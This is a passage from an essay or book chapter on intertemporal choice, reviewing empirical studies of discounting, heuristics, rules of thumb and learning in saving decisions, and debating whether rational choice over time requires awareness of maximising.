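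Several rules of this kind now exist as formulas, which makes it possible to test how well they predict what people choose. The one that Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) put forward in *Money Earlier or Later?* uses the difference in money, the difference in time, and each of these differences as a proportion of the average of the two options:

P(wait) = L[b₀ + b₁(x₂ − x₁) + b₂(x₂ − x₁)/x* + b₃(t₂ − t₁) + b₄(t₂ − t₁)/t*]

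Here x₁ and x₂ are the two amounts, t₁ and t₂ are the two delays, and x* and t* are their averages. The b's are weights, and L is a function that turns any number into a probability.

Suppose both weights on money are 0.1, both weights on time are −0.1, and b₀ is zero. Someone offered $10 today or $20 tomorrow will wait with a probability of 0.68. If both options are delayed by ten days, the probability rises to 0.72, because one day is a small proportion of ten. If the sums are instead $100 today and $200 tomorrow, the probability is above 0.99. The formula therefore predicts more patience with later dates and larger sums, without calculating a value for either option.

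Ericson and colleagues gave 1,000 people online 25 hypothetical choices each, using five different wordings. For example, some people chose between "$5 today" and "$10 in 4 weeks", while others chose between $5 today and that amount plus 100 per cent in four weeks. The researchers fitted each model to three-quarters of the data, tested it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this 100 times. They scored each model by the average gap between the probability it gave to waiting and what the person chose, so lower scores are better and a coin flip would score 0.5. Their own formula scored 0.40, while constant discounting, hyperbolic discounting and present bias all scored 0.49.

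The discounting models' scores are suspiciously bad, which makes this result weaker evidence against discounting than it looks. A model that ignored the options and always predicted the average rate of waiting scored 0.47, better than any of them. The discounting models did badly partly because of how they accounted for people's mistakes. The sums ranged from one cent to $100,000, and the models treated a $1 difference in value as equally easy to detect whether the sums were small or large. When Ericson and colleagues instead assumed that mistakes depend on the ratio between the two values, the discounting models scored between 0.41 and 0.42, only just behind the comparison formula.

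Wulff and van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, extended the analysis of the same data. They made a similar change to the discounting models, fitted every model to each person separately, and scored the models with a method better suited to predicted probabilities. The discounting models then did better than the comparison rules. All the models also predicted much better when fitted to individuals, which suggests that people do not all decide in the same way.

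This does not show that people discount after all. Wulff and van den Bos suspect that discounting models measure behaviour well but may be wrong about the thinking behind it, and they doubt that choices alone can settle the question. The data are also an odd test of how people choose over time, because the sums went up to about four times the average yearly income in the United States, but no wait was longer than six weeks.

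### Watching people look

Psychologists can learn more about how people choose by recording what they look at before they decide. Reeck and colleagues put the two amounts and the two delays in boxes on a screen, and each box showed its contents only while the mouse was over it. Someone who evaluates each option should tend to move from an amount to its own delay, while someone who compares the options should tend to move from one amount to the other and from one delay to the other.

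The 193 participants fell into two groups of similar size, one for each pattern. The pattern depended much more on the person than on the sums and delays. Those who compared the options were about 60 per cent more likely to choose the larger, later sum. Wording also swayed them, and they were more willing to wait if the later sum was the default and they had to ask for the earlier one. Those who looked at one option at a time showed no such effect.

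These differences might just mean that patient people look at screens in a particular way. So Reeck and colleagues ran the experiment again with 207 new people and made some boxes open a second late. The lag made it slightly annoying for half the participants to move between an amount and its delay, and for the other half to move between the two options. The first group, who could compare the options more easily, were more patient. The researchers estimated that this group would have wanted $820 today in place of $1,000 in a month, while the second group would have settled for $725.

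If a one-second delay can change the price of a month's wait by $95, people are probably not applying a fixed discount factor. The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about asking people how they decide. Most participants thought the delays had made no difference to their choices, and only six worked out what the delays were for, even when the researchers made them guess.

Amasino, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Amount and time exert independent influences on intertemporal choice*, found stronger support for comparison. Their participants chose between a smaller sum that day and a larger one up to a year later, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers tested two versions of a model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until there is enough to decide. In the first, she compares the two amounts with each other and the two delays with each other. In the second,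 she combines each option's amount and delay into a value, then weighs the values. The first version fitted 107 of 117 people better, and 99 of 100 in a second sample.

The 107 and the 99 come from people's choices and how long they took, not from where they looked, so they measure something different from the even split that Reeck and colleagues found and need not contradict it. The eye movements were more mixed. Patient people tended to look from one amount to the other and largely ignored the delays, whereas impatient people looked back and forth within each option more. The patient people also decided faster, so their patience does not seem to come from carefully adding up future rewards.

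Even people who look at one option at a time may not be discounting. Someone who looks at "$48.80" and then at "4 weeks" has probably considered the two together, but we cannot tell from her eye movements whether she multiplied anything. She may only have thought that four weeks was a long time to wait for that amount.

### Shrinking money without delaying it

Discounting in your head takes awkward arithmetic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested how well people do that arithmetic when no delay is involved. In an ordinary task, participants might have to say how much money today would be as good as $50 in 12 months. In the matched task, they had to say how much money would be as good as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 per cent each time, and paid immediately.

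The matched task has a right answer. Shrinking $50 by 4% once leaves $48, doing it 12 times leaves about $30.63, and doing it 48 times leaves about $7.05. Impatience is irrelevant, because all the money comes at once. Any other answer is a mistake, and it can cost the person who makes it money.

With delays, the 500 participants showed the usual hyperbolic pattern, in which people are very impatient over short periods and less impatient per year over longer ones. Without delays, they did nearly the same thing, undervaluing sums that had shrunk a few times and overvaluing sums that had shrunk many times. Implied yearly impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay, and by 4.8 points, or 86 per cent as much, for each extra 12 steps of shrinking. Fitting the present-bias formula to the shrinking task gives a β of 0.85, which an economist might take as evidence that people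 favour the present, although every payment was immediate.

Each person also tended to give similar answers in both tasks. The correlation was 0.34, which is about as high as researchers find when they ask people the same questions about delayed money twice, several months apart.

Enke and colleagues then asked 645 other people how certain they were that they had valued delayed sums correctly. In three-quarters of cases, people had some doubt. When they faced the same question again later in the session, they gave a different answer 60 per cent of the time. Where people were both certain and consistent, the fall in impatience was only a tenth as large as in other cases. When the researchers made the arithmetic harder by writing $40 as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" and set a time limit, people became more doubtful and the hyperbolic pattern grew stronger.

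Most of the choices about delay were hypothetical, so the researchers could ask about waits of up to seven years. But another 500 people made choices about real food-delivery vouchers over periods of up to a year, and doubt and inconsistency were associated with the hyperbolic pattern there too.

These results suggest that much of what economists had taken for a preference for the present is error in combining amounts with delays. We can't tell from them what people do instead of calculating. Any rule that gives too little weight to the length of a delay would produce the pattern, such as ignoring differences that seem small. The people who were certain and consistent chose much as a constant discounter would, but they too may have done so without calculating a discounted value, by following a rule of thumb such as insisting on a fixed return per year.

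Someone who suspects she has got the value wrong is not aware that she is maximising, even if her choice happens to be the best one. On the evidence of these doubts, most of these choices would fail the awareness requirement, even though they were far simpler than deciding how much to pay into a pension.

People may still be discounting unconsciously, but the calculation would have to be a rough one that goes wrong in much the same way as conscious arithmetic. If they handled real delays fluently, as they catch a ball without doing any physics, and were bad only at the artificial shrinking task, they should have come much closer to constant discounting when the delays were real, unless their underlying tastes happen to imitate the errors people make in arithmetic. It would also be hard to explain why the same people lean the same way in both tasks.

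Besides making errors, people seem to give some special weight to money they can have today, though much less than economists had inferred from the hyperbolic pattern. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months into the future, keeping the gap between them the same, people became slightly more patient, by about 4 percentage points a year. In the shrinking task, the equivalent change made them look less patient, by about the same amount.

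## Why do people rarely think in terms of maximising over time?

People make mistakes when they have to reduce $50 by 4 per cent twelve times, and planning a lifetime of saving is a far bigger calculation. Suppose a saver picks one of ten levels of saving each year for forty years. That makes 10⁴⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to get through them all.

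Nobody has to check them all, because the saver can work backwards from the last year. If she has no heirs, the best thing to do in year 40 is to spend whatever she has left, so she knows what each level of wealth is worth to her at that point. In year 39 she takes each level of wealth w in turn and tries each level of saving s. If her income is y and there is no interest, she looks for the s that gives the largest value of

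u(w − s) + δV₄₀(s + y)

where V₄₀ is the list of values she has just worked out for year 40. The results give her a list for year 39, which she uses for year 38, and so on back to the present. With 100 levels of wealth, 40 years and 10 choices, this takes 40,000 evaluations. The method saves so much work because what she should do with £50,000 at 60 doesn't depend on how she came to have it.

Uncertain income makes the task bigger again. If she might earn any of three incomes next year, each evaluation becomes an average over three results, so she has 120,000 results to calculate. If a bad year also makes further bad years more likely, she needs a separate entry for each combination of wealth and income. With 20 levels of income, that comes to 2.4 million results. At one a minute, eight hours a day, they would take her just under fourteen years. Even economists began to solve realistic versions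 of the problem only around 1989, when they had fast enough computers.

The difficulty of maximising over time is a good explanation of why people don't do the whole calculation, but a weaker one of why they seldom think about the goal. Chess players can't calculate a game to the end either, but they think about winning all the time.

### A million years of practice

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people could learn roughly optimal behaviour by trial and error. If so, they would not need to think about maximising. Allen and Carroll (2001), in *Individual Learning About Consumption*, tested this idea on simulated consumers with uncertain incomes who could save but not borrow.

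The exact solution to their problem is a curve with no formula, but a simple rule comes very close. The consumer spends her average income, plus 23 per cent of any money she has above a target, or minus 23 per cent of any shortfall. The target is about 1.24 years' income, including what she has just earned. If she earns £30,000 on average and has £45,000 in hand, she spends about £31,800. A consumer who knew the exact solution would give up only about a day's income, once, to avoid using this rule for ever. She would give up nearly seven months' income to avoid having to spend everything she had each year.

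Allen and Carroll then gave 1,000 simulated consumers 400 versions of the rule, with different targets and percentages, and had them search for a good one by trying them out. Twenty of the versions were good, so a consumer choosing at random had a 5 per cent chance of picking one. Consumers who tried every version once, for fifty years each, found a good one only about a quarter of the time, despite 20,000 years of experience. They needed four million years to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time.

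Learning is this slow because the effects of spending a little more today are small and spread over decades, so a few lucky or unlucky years can easily hide them. A more efficient search that tested only four versions would still take about 10,000 years.

Yet many households save about as much as the theory recommends. American surveys have long found that the typical household under 50 has savings, excluding its home, worth between a few weeks' and a few months' income. Under plausible assumptions, that is close to the best amount. People are unlikely to find this amount by intuition, since economists failed to find it until they had computers. Allen and Carroll think people probably learn from one another, and point out that personal finance books give much the same advice. If so, the saver who copies her father is fairly typical.

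People may also have a quicker way to learn alone. Howitt and Özak, in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, gave simulated consumers a similar problem but had them learn from their latest mistake. Each year, the consumer checks whether the last pound she spent the year before would have done her more good now, after discounting. If so, she spent too much and adjusts her spending rule. The average loss fell to around 1 per cent of consumption in under 25 periods.

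Such a consumer compares one year with the next instead of estimating a lifetime total, and this is much closer to how people think about money. Nobody follows the procedure literally, because it involves updating nine numbers a year and inverting a matrix, but Howitt and Özak believe that most of it can be put into everyday language. The simulation shows that someone could learn to save well without thinking about maximising, but it doesn't show that people actually learn this way.

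### What a rule of thumb costs

If simple rules work nearly as well as the full calculation, people lose little by ignoring it. Winter, Schlafmann and Rodepeter (2011), in *Rules of Thumb in Life-Cycle Saving Decisions*, simulated 100,000 households to find out how much three such rules would cost them:

- Spend all of each year's income.
- Add up current wealth and all the income still to come, and spread the total evenly over the years that remain.
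- In an ordinary or bad year, spend up to the average income if there is enough money. In a good year, spend the average plus 30 per cent of the excess.

A loss of 5 per cent means that a household using the rule would need 5 per cent more to spend every year to be as well off as one that solved the full problem. The ranges below cover three education groups with different income paths, assuming that nobody knows how long they will live.

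| Income | Spend all income | Spread wealth evenly | Save most of any excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0–0.4% | 1.1–3.0% | 0–0.4% |
| Varies from year to year | 15.6–24.2% | 5.0–8.5% | 3.5–6.4% |
| Rises and falls that last | 11.0–16.9% | 3.4–4.2% | 6.5–8.8% |
| Rises and falls that last, very cautious household | 118.5–160.2% | 39.1–59.5% | 113.0–140.8% |

In each of the first three rows, at least one rule leads to a loss of less than 10 per cent. Losses become large when a household lives entirely on a fluctuating income, and enormous for very cautious households. In these simulations, when consumption halves, an extra pound becomes worth eight times as much to an ordinary household and 512 times as much to a very cautious one. Saving too little for a lasting fall in income is therefore disastrous for a very cautious household.

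Rules of thumb do better in the table than they would in real life. Households in the simulation go on receiving an income after they retire, so those that never save still have some money. Spreading wealth evenly also requires a household to estimate everything it will ever earn, which Winter and colleagues assumed it would do without bias. Someone who follows that rule does think about a total over time, but of money rather than utility.

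Many people seem to use rules. Winter and colleagues cite a survey by Johannes Binswanger and Katherine Carman in which planners, users of rules of thumb and unsystematic savers each made up about a third of households. The users of rules had about as much wealth as the planners. But a study of older Americans found that their saving was closer to the optimal solution than to either of two simple rules. This is not evidence that they calculated, because households can arrive at nearly optimal saving by copying others or by following a better rule than the two in the study.

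People lose little by using a rule instead of solving the full problem, which helps to explain why they keep their rules. Someone who is 5 per cent worse off than she might have been never sees how she would have lived otherwise, so nothing prompts her to look for a better method. But small losses cannot be a household's reason for using a rule, because the household would have to solve the full problem to find out how small they are.

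### Knowing when to stop

An ideal maximiser would stop thinking when another hour of thought was no longer worth the time and effort. But to know this, she would have to estimate how much that hour would improve her plan, which may be harder than making the plan. Winter and colleagues note that anyone who tries to explain rules of thumb as the best choice, given the effort calculation takes, may run into a regress, because working out how much to calculate also takes calculation.

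In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing the search for the best option with a search for one that is good enough. A person sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. The standard rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. Simon soon named this approach satisficing.

Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Each one she views is worth between 0 and 100 to her, with every value equally likely, and each viewing costs her 2. If she takes the first flat worth at least 80, she will view five on average, at a cost of 10. The flat she takes will be worth 90 on average, which leaves her with 80. This is the best she can do on average, because if she had found a flat worth exactly 80, one more viewing would improve on it by an average of 2, which is what the viewing costs.

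A standard of 60 would leave her with 75, hardly any worse. A standard of 95 would leave her with 57.5, because she would have to view twenty flats. So someone who is a little too easily satisfied does nearly as well as the ideal maximiser, while someone who holds out for a flat close to the best does much worse. Someone who happens to set her standard at 80 chooses exactly as the maximiser would, without working anything out.

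Experiments on search tasks fit this account quite well. In two experiments, Winter and colleagues found that people used rules of thumb that were nearly optimal. However, someone looking for a flat soon finds out what is on offer and can adjust her standard. Someone saving for old age gets very little feedback of this kind, and she only does it once.

Satisficing explains why people stop thinking, but they must also have some way of deciding when to start. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), a conference abstract, suggests that people begin to deliberate only when a signal, such as a bad feeling or a conflict between aims, is strong enough for the likely benefit to justify the effort. A saver would then leave her pension alone for years, until it began to worry her. The idea is plausible, but the abstract reports no experiment that tests it.

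### Aiming at something else

Even if thinking took no time or effort, it might be a bad idea to think about one's total happiness all the time. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that the desire for pleasure defeats its own aim if it becomes too dominant, which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. A tennis player enjoys a match because she wants to win it. If she keeps checking how much she is enjoying herself, she will lose interest in the score and with it most of the pleasure. Much the same is true of friendship and research.

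Sidgwick thought that people could keep happiness as their ultimate aim but should limit how often they consciously pursue it. For example, someone could decide that playing tennis makes her life go better, and then not think about how well her life is going while she plays.

The paradox gives people a good reason not to think about maximising, but it is a weak explanation of why they don't. Most tennis players have never counted their pleasures, so they never had to train themselves to stop. The paradox also has little bearing on pensions, because people don't pay into them for enjoyment. A saver can ask whether she is paying in the right amount without spoiling any pleasure.

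### Feelings that have done the adding

Perhaps people do estimate long-run totals but don't notice. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued for a view of this kind in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025), and it also appears in the later talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. On this view, people are built to learn by reinforcement. They find certain things rewarding, and from experience they learn a value for each action, which is a prediction of the reward that will follow it over time. They then act on these values.

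Sripada extends the view well beyond simple habits, holding that attention, self-control and deliberation could all depend on learned values, so that even stopping to think is an action with a value. New things can also become rewarding. A child who watches the Detroit Lions with her father may come to care about the team for the rest of her life. When she buys a season ticket, she thinks about the Lions and experiences the expected total only as a feeling that the ticket is worth having. On this view, the saver who goes by her unease would be typical.

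This would neatly explain why people can be sensible about the future without thinking about a total. But Sripada calls it an open empirical question whether people have this architecture. Critics object that some actions bypass value altogether, that different systems in the mind have no shared scale, and that people's preferences shift with the other options on offer. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, Sripada replies partly by separating the claim that some mechanism in the brain compares options on a common scale from the claim that a person's choices fit a single utility function, as economists assume. Inconsistent choices count against the second claim, but the first could still be true.

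Saving for old age is an especially hard case for learned values. Winter and colleagues point out that people make each such decision only once, so they can't return to age 30 and try saving more. Howitt and Özak also describe earlier simulations by Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig, in which consumers gradually adjusted the strength of each spending rule according to the utility that followed. The consumers learned badly, even when they could choose the optimal rule. If the saver's unease is a good guide, she probably learned much of it from other people.

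### Habit and memory

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) also found evidence against reinforcement learning in the kind of task where psychologists most expected to find such learning. The analysis covered seven data sets from 594 people, who had to learn which of three keys to press for each of two to six pictures. After each press they found out whether they had been right, although in one version the feedback was sometimes misleading.

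Each picture had two wrong keys. A person who learns from rewards should become less likely to press a wrong key each time it fails. When there were only a few pictures, people did avoid the wrong keys they had already tried. But five of the groups also worked with six pictures at once, and people in four of these groups then seemed to stop learning from their errors. In two sets of data, when people made errors late in learning, they mostly pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

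Collins found that two processes together could explain this. Working memory stores recent results, but it holds only a few and loses them quickly. A slow habit process also makes a person more likely to repeat the key she last pressed for a picture, whether it was right or wrong. This combination predicted people's choices better than a combination of working memory and reinforcement learning did.

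Someone who relied only on this habit would do no better than chance, because it strengthens mistakes as readily as successes. But if memory leads her to the right key most of the time, she presses that key more often, which strengthens the habit of pressing it. To an observer, she then seems to have learned the value of each key.

Two further studies suggest that people's choices depend more on memory than psychologists had assumed. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, found that models predicted people's choices well only if they included flexible memories, and not just a few running estimates of reward. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, people chose repeatedly between four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. The model that best described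 their choices replaced the value of the chosen option with its latest payoff, whereas standard reinforcement learning would have moved the old value only part of the way towards that payoff.

Collins does not rule out reinforcement learning, which may matter more in other tasks or work through memory itself. People in these tasks also learned immediately whether they had chosen well, so they never had to give up something now for a larger reward later. The results therefore count against one popular account of how people learn from rewards, but they do not show whether people have learned values for things like saving.

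Both accounts explain why a person need not think about a total, but they have different implications for the saver. If Sripada is right, her unease predicts how her life will go, and it should change when her prospects do. If she keeps paying in 300 a month out of habit, she has no such prediction, and the amount is right only if somebody thought about it, or got lucky, at the start.

### Prudence without a maximum

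People may seldom think about maximising a total because there isn't one, although each explanation so far has assumed there is. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that people have no universal scale of value for everyday choices, and can compare options only with respect to something more specific, such as their current goals. For example, a person can say which of two jobs is better for her career and which is better for her family, but if nothing combines the two, she has no total to think about.

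Schmidtz (2025), in *Assumptions in Decision Science*, argues that being prudent generally has little to do with being a maximiser. Calculating expected utility makes sense in a casino, where people know the odds and the stakes. Elsewhere, they often cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Filling in the formula with guesses would not improve their decisions, and Schmidtz thinks people avoid doing so because they are rational.

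Choices also change the person who makes them. Someone deciding whether to become a nurse or a musician may adapt to either life, and at 50 care about things that mean little to her now. To add up the utility of each life, she must decide whether to use her present tastes or those she would develop. An economist can write a formula in which tastes change with experience, but the person choosing would have to predict her future tastes and decide how much weight to give them.

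Schmidtz recommends asking what would be better than the present situation, which people can often answer without any idea of what would be best. They also need to judge when they have enough. Schmidtz cites Adam Smith's worry about workers who work overtime to buy trinkets when they could have had leisure instead.

This describes ordinary prudence well, and it fits the evidence that people think mostly about the near future and particular plans. But looking for improvements one at a time has a weakness. Schmidtz illustrates it with a teenager choosing between the best-paid job available now and college. The job is an immediate improvement, while college makes her poorer for several years before she can earn more. If she considers only the next step, she will take the job. She has to compare the two paths over many years to see the case for college, but she can do that without supposing that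 either is the best possible life.

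## Can people be rational over time if they rarely think about maximising?

Schmidtz's teenager can choose college without asking whether it leads to the best life open to her. Suppose a maximiser in her place would also have chosen college. Most people would call her choice rational, but anyone who accepts the awareness requirement has to disagree, because she had no idea that she was maximising. Behind her case is a conflict between three claims, each of which seems plausible:

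- Choosing rationally over time requires awareness that one is maximising one's utility over time.
- People seldom have this awareness.
- People often choose rationally over time.

These claims cannot all be true. If someone makes a hundred intertemporal choices in a month and is aware of maximising in only two of them, the awareness requirement implies that at most two were rational.

### Perhaps people are mostly irrational

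A defender of the requirement can accept that people seldom choose rationally over time. But if her only reason is that they lack awareness, she is repeating the requirement, which won't persuade anyone who doubts it. She needs evidence that people choose badly by a standard that doesn't depend on awareness.

The usual evidence that people are irrational over time is that they do not discount the future at a constant rate. Researchers have linked this pattern to poor saving, addiction and obesity, and many consider it irrational. Callender argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that it is often rational.

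The argument relies on Halevy's distinction between dynamic consistency, stationarity and time invariance. Suppose a person is choosing between $100 now and $120 in a week. Stationarity requires that her preference today stay the same if both payments are delayed equally. Time invariance requires that she choose the same way whatever day she gets the offer. Any two of the three conditions entail the other. Someone who violates stationarity may therefore be violating time invariance rather than dynamic consistency, in which case she still keeps to her plans.

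For example, suppose a company offers a woman £100 now or £125 in a year. She values money equally at every date, but she thinks the company is as likely to be shaky as sound. A sound company has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, and a shaky one has a 50 per cent chance. The company therefore has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the first year, which makes the £125 worth £87.50, so she takes the £100. The company also offers her £100 in ten years or £125 in eleven. Its chance of surviving is about 17.5 per cent for ten years and 15.7 per cent for eleven. These options are worth about £17.48 and £19.64, so she plans to wait for the £125.

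If the company is still in business after ten years, it is almost certainly sound. The £125 is then worth about £112 to her, so she waits, as she planned. She violated stationarity and invariance, but she kept to her plan and maximised her expected total throughout. An economist who saw only her choices on the first day might conclude that she was biased towards the present.

Callender suggests that steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy for people who face high mortality, scarce meals and uncertain lodging. Critics can reply that such people are discounting for risk, whereas the norm of constant discounting applies only to preferences about time itself. But in our world people age, face risks and die as time passes, and Callender doubts that the preferences of a being unaffected by these are much of a guide to how people should discount. Experimenters have not controlled for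 everything that comes with delay, so their results don't show that people violate a norm that applies only to time itself.

Studies that question people at two different times provide better evidence because they can detect a real change of preference. Callender cites one from rural Nigeria, in which 43.4 per cent of subjects were inconsistent. However, inconsistency without a violation of stationarity was associated with being short of cash after unexpected falls in income. Such a fall is new information, and taking money sooner after becoming poorer can be sensible. Changes of taste can be harmless too. Callender thinks we might find someone strange, not rational, if he bought a bright orange car only because he had wanted one ten years earlier. A trader could in principle take money from a person whose preferences reverse, but he would need to know when she would change her mind and at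 what prices.

This defence does not cover every case. Enke and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when nothing was delayed, so much of it seems to be error rather than a response to risk, even if the same pattern is sensible in other settings. But people who misjudge the value of $50 by a few dollars will still choose correctly when one option is clearly better. More than half of the Nigerian subjects were consistent, and many American households save about as much as the theory recommends. People make many mistakes over time, but they seem to choose well much more often than they think about maximising.

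### Perhaps people maximise without noticing

Or people may represent the total unconsciously. Their choices alone are poor evidence for this, because someone who compares amounts with amounts and delays with delays will often choose the same option as someone who works out each option's total.

A researcher would have to find a state inside the person, such as a feeling or a pattern of brain activity, that varies with the total itself. At the fork, for example, the state should be the same for 10 units after two steps as for 8.1 units at once, and it should change if either option becomes better or worse. The researcher would also have to show that changing the state changes the choice. Otherwise, the state might be a by-product that doesn't affect the choice.

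Even finding such a state would not show that people are aware of maximising. When someone's pupils widen in dim light, her nervous system must be registering the brightness, but she need not know that they are widening. Similarly, a saver's unease might match her expected losses exactly while she thinks she is just a worrier. Unconscious representation resolves the conflict only if representing the total is enough for rational choice, and accepting that means giving up the awareness requirement.

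A defender might instead count the saver as aware if she would recognise what she was doing when asked. But if asked why she pays in 300 a month, she would probably say that she wants to be able to heat her house when she is 70. This is a good reason, but it has nothing to do with a maximum. If she were then asked whether a different amount would be better overall, she might well be unsure, as people usually were about the much simpler choices that Enke and colleagues gave them.

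### Standing by a choice

A weaker requirement is that the saver would endorse her choice if she reflected on it. She would not need to have any particular thought when she chose, so many more people could meet this requirement.

This condition may be too easy to meet. The saver who copies her father would be pleased to hear that 300 is the best amount, but she might have been just as pleased with 100 if someone had made a good case for it. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, suggests a stricter condition for the moral case. He describes a man who acts out of love for his wife, without calculating what would do the most good, but who would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Similarly, a saver could ignore the total for years but be ready to change her contributions if she learned that they were making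 her life worse. Someone who would pay in 300 whatever she learned would not meet this stricter condition.

What a person endorses also depends on when she reflects. Callender imagines someone who discounts the future steeply but at a constant rate and spends a fortune in one wild weekend. She might have endorsed the plan on Friday, but on Monday she regrets it. To decide which judgement counts, we need some view about what she ought to care about, and reflection alone doesn't provide one.

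### A standard for choices, not a method

Utilitarians have faced a similar problem. According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would do more good overall. Critics objected that this is impractical, because people cannot work out all the consequences before they act. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that such critics confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. Railton similarly separates objective consequentialism, which concerns the acts that actually have the best results, from subjective consequentialism, which requires people to aim at the best results whenever they choose.

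Thoma's *Decision Theory* distinguishes between using expected utility theory to judge a choice and using it to make one. A person's act can be rational by the theory even if she did not use the theory to choose it, and the theory could be a good standard for judging choices even if it is a bad guide to making them. If we treat choice over time the same way, maximising is the standard for judging a choice, not the method of making it. For example, suppose a saver picks the best plan six times out of ten when she calculates, and eight times out of ten when she follows a rule of thumb. If her mistakes are equally bad either way, she meets the standard better by following the rule.

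This resolves the conflict, because people can often make choices that meet the standard while seldom thinking about it. But it does so by applying the standard to the choice and not to the person who makes it, so the saver who copies her father meets it as fully as anyone. *Feeling Utilitarian* (2003) makes a related criticism of Railton's position, on which people can have any motives they like. It argues that the position neglects moral psychology and so does not fully answer critics who think utilitarianism alienates people.

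Thoma discusses a condition from the philosopher James Joyce that concerns the person choosing. Nobody can consider everything that might matter to a decision, so people solve a simplified version of the problem. Joyce thinks this is rational to the extent that they are justified in believing that the full problem has the same solution. A saver could be justified in believing this if she got her rule from a reliable adviser, but not if she got it from a horoscope. She does not need to have the belief in mind when she pays in. Thoma points out that this condition may still be too strict, because simplifying a problem can save enough effort to justify a slightly worse answer.

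### The billiard player and the leaves

Some people will want to say that as-if maximisation is enough, whatever happens inside the person. Economists have long used this idea to defend their models. Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1948 that expected utility theory does not require people to calculate consciously, only to behave as if they did. They compared people to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that he works out the paths of the balls with complicated equations, even if he has never seen the equations.

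Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, call a theory behaviourally realistic if it correctly describes what people do, and psychologically realistic if it correctly describes how they think. For example, equations may describe a billiards player's shots very well, even though he is probably just thinking about where he wants the cue ball to stop.

This may be all an economist needs to predict behaviour, but rationality seems to require more. Friedman also observed that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each were seeking as much sunlight as possible. This may help us predict where leaves will grow, but nobody thinks the leaves are rational.

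As-if assumptions can succeed even when no individual behaves like a maximiser. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski describe a simulated market in which computer programs made random bids and offers. The market was still efficient, because budgets limited what the programs could do.

Another problem is that we can describe almost any behaviour as maximising if we are free to choose the utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could count them as maximising by saying that they enjoy a bargain on groceries more, but if we can adjust the utilities to fit every choice, nobody could ever fail to maximise. The agent who plans to go right at the fork and then goes left would count as maximising both times, because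 we could say that its tastes changed when it arrived.

We can get a similar result by redescribing the options. Someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c seems irrational, because her preferences are circular. But the circle disappears if we treat "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as different options. Thoma reports John Broome's solution that some differences are irrational to care about. An as-if theory needs a principle of this kind to rule anything out, and the principle cannot come from people's choices.

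### Would more realistic models help?

Behavioural economists have tried to make the standard theory more realistic, for example by adding present bias. Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2010 that the resulting models rely on as-if reasoning as much as the standard theory does. Someone who multiplies future benefits by both β and δ has to do more arithmetic than someone who uses δ alone. Gigerenzer and others therefore prefer models in which people follow simple rules.

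However, these models may be as-if models too. Few people could work out in their heads the comparison formula that Ericson and colleagues tested. Rubinstein's similarity procedure is much easier to follow, but it does not cover every choice. So even if one of these models predicts choices well, people may not be following its rule.

People who rarely think about maximising may still be doing it unconsciously. Most people could not calculate on paper how far away an object is from the slightly different images in their two eyes, but their brains do something equivalent all the time. Difficult arithmetic is good evidence that people aren't calculating consciously, but weaker evidence that they aren't calculating unconsciously. Researchers have to use other methods to find out how people choose, such as tracking where they look.

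### What a representation theorem proves

Representation theorems are mathematical results showing that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, some formula ranks her options exactly as she does. These theorems can give the impression that if her choices are consistent enough, they must reveal the utilities and discount factor she is using.

Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved a theorem of this kind for discounting in 1982. It covers choices between single rewards, each available at a particular date. Four of its five conditions are common requirements for a well-behaved utility function, and the fifth is stationarity. If a person's preferences satisfy all five, then for any discount factor between 0 and 1, we can assign utilities to the rewards so that she always prefers the one with the higher discounted utility.

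The theorem therefore does not pick out one discount factor as hers. With a discount factor of 0.9, the options at the fork, 5 units now or 10 after two steps, are worth 5 and 8.1. If we square the utilities and use a discount factor of 0.81, they are worth 25 and 0.81² × 100 = 65.61, the squares of the original values. Squaring positive numbers never changes their order, so the two formulas agree about every choice between single rewards. Choices between series of rewards could rule out one of these formulas, but those choices would still fit any other procedure that ranked the options in the same way.

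In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) makes a similar point about probability. If someone's preferences let us represent her as having probabilities, we can also represent her as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that she maximises expected utility. So being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them.

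*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, discusses how hard it can be to tell whether two representations describe different ways of thinking. For example, one agent might multiply utilities by discount factors, while another adds their logarithms, as people do with a slide rule. These could be two ways of thinking, or two descriptions of the same one.

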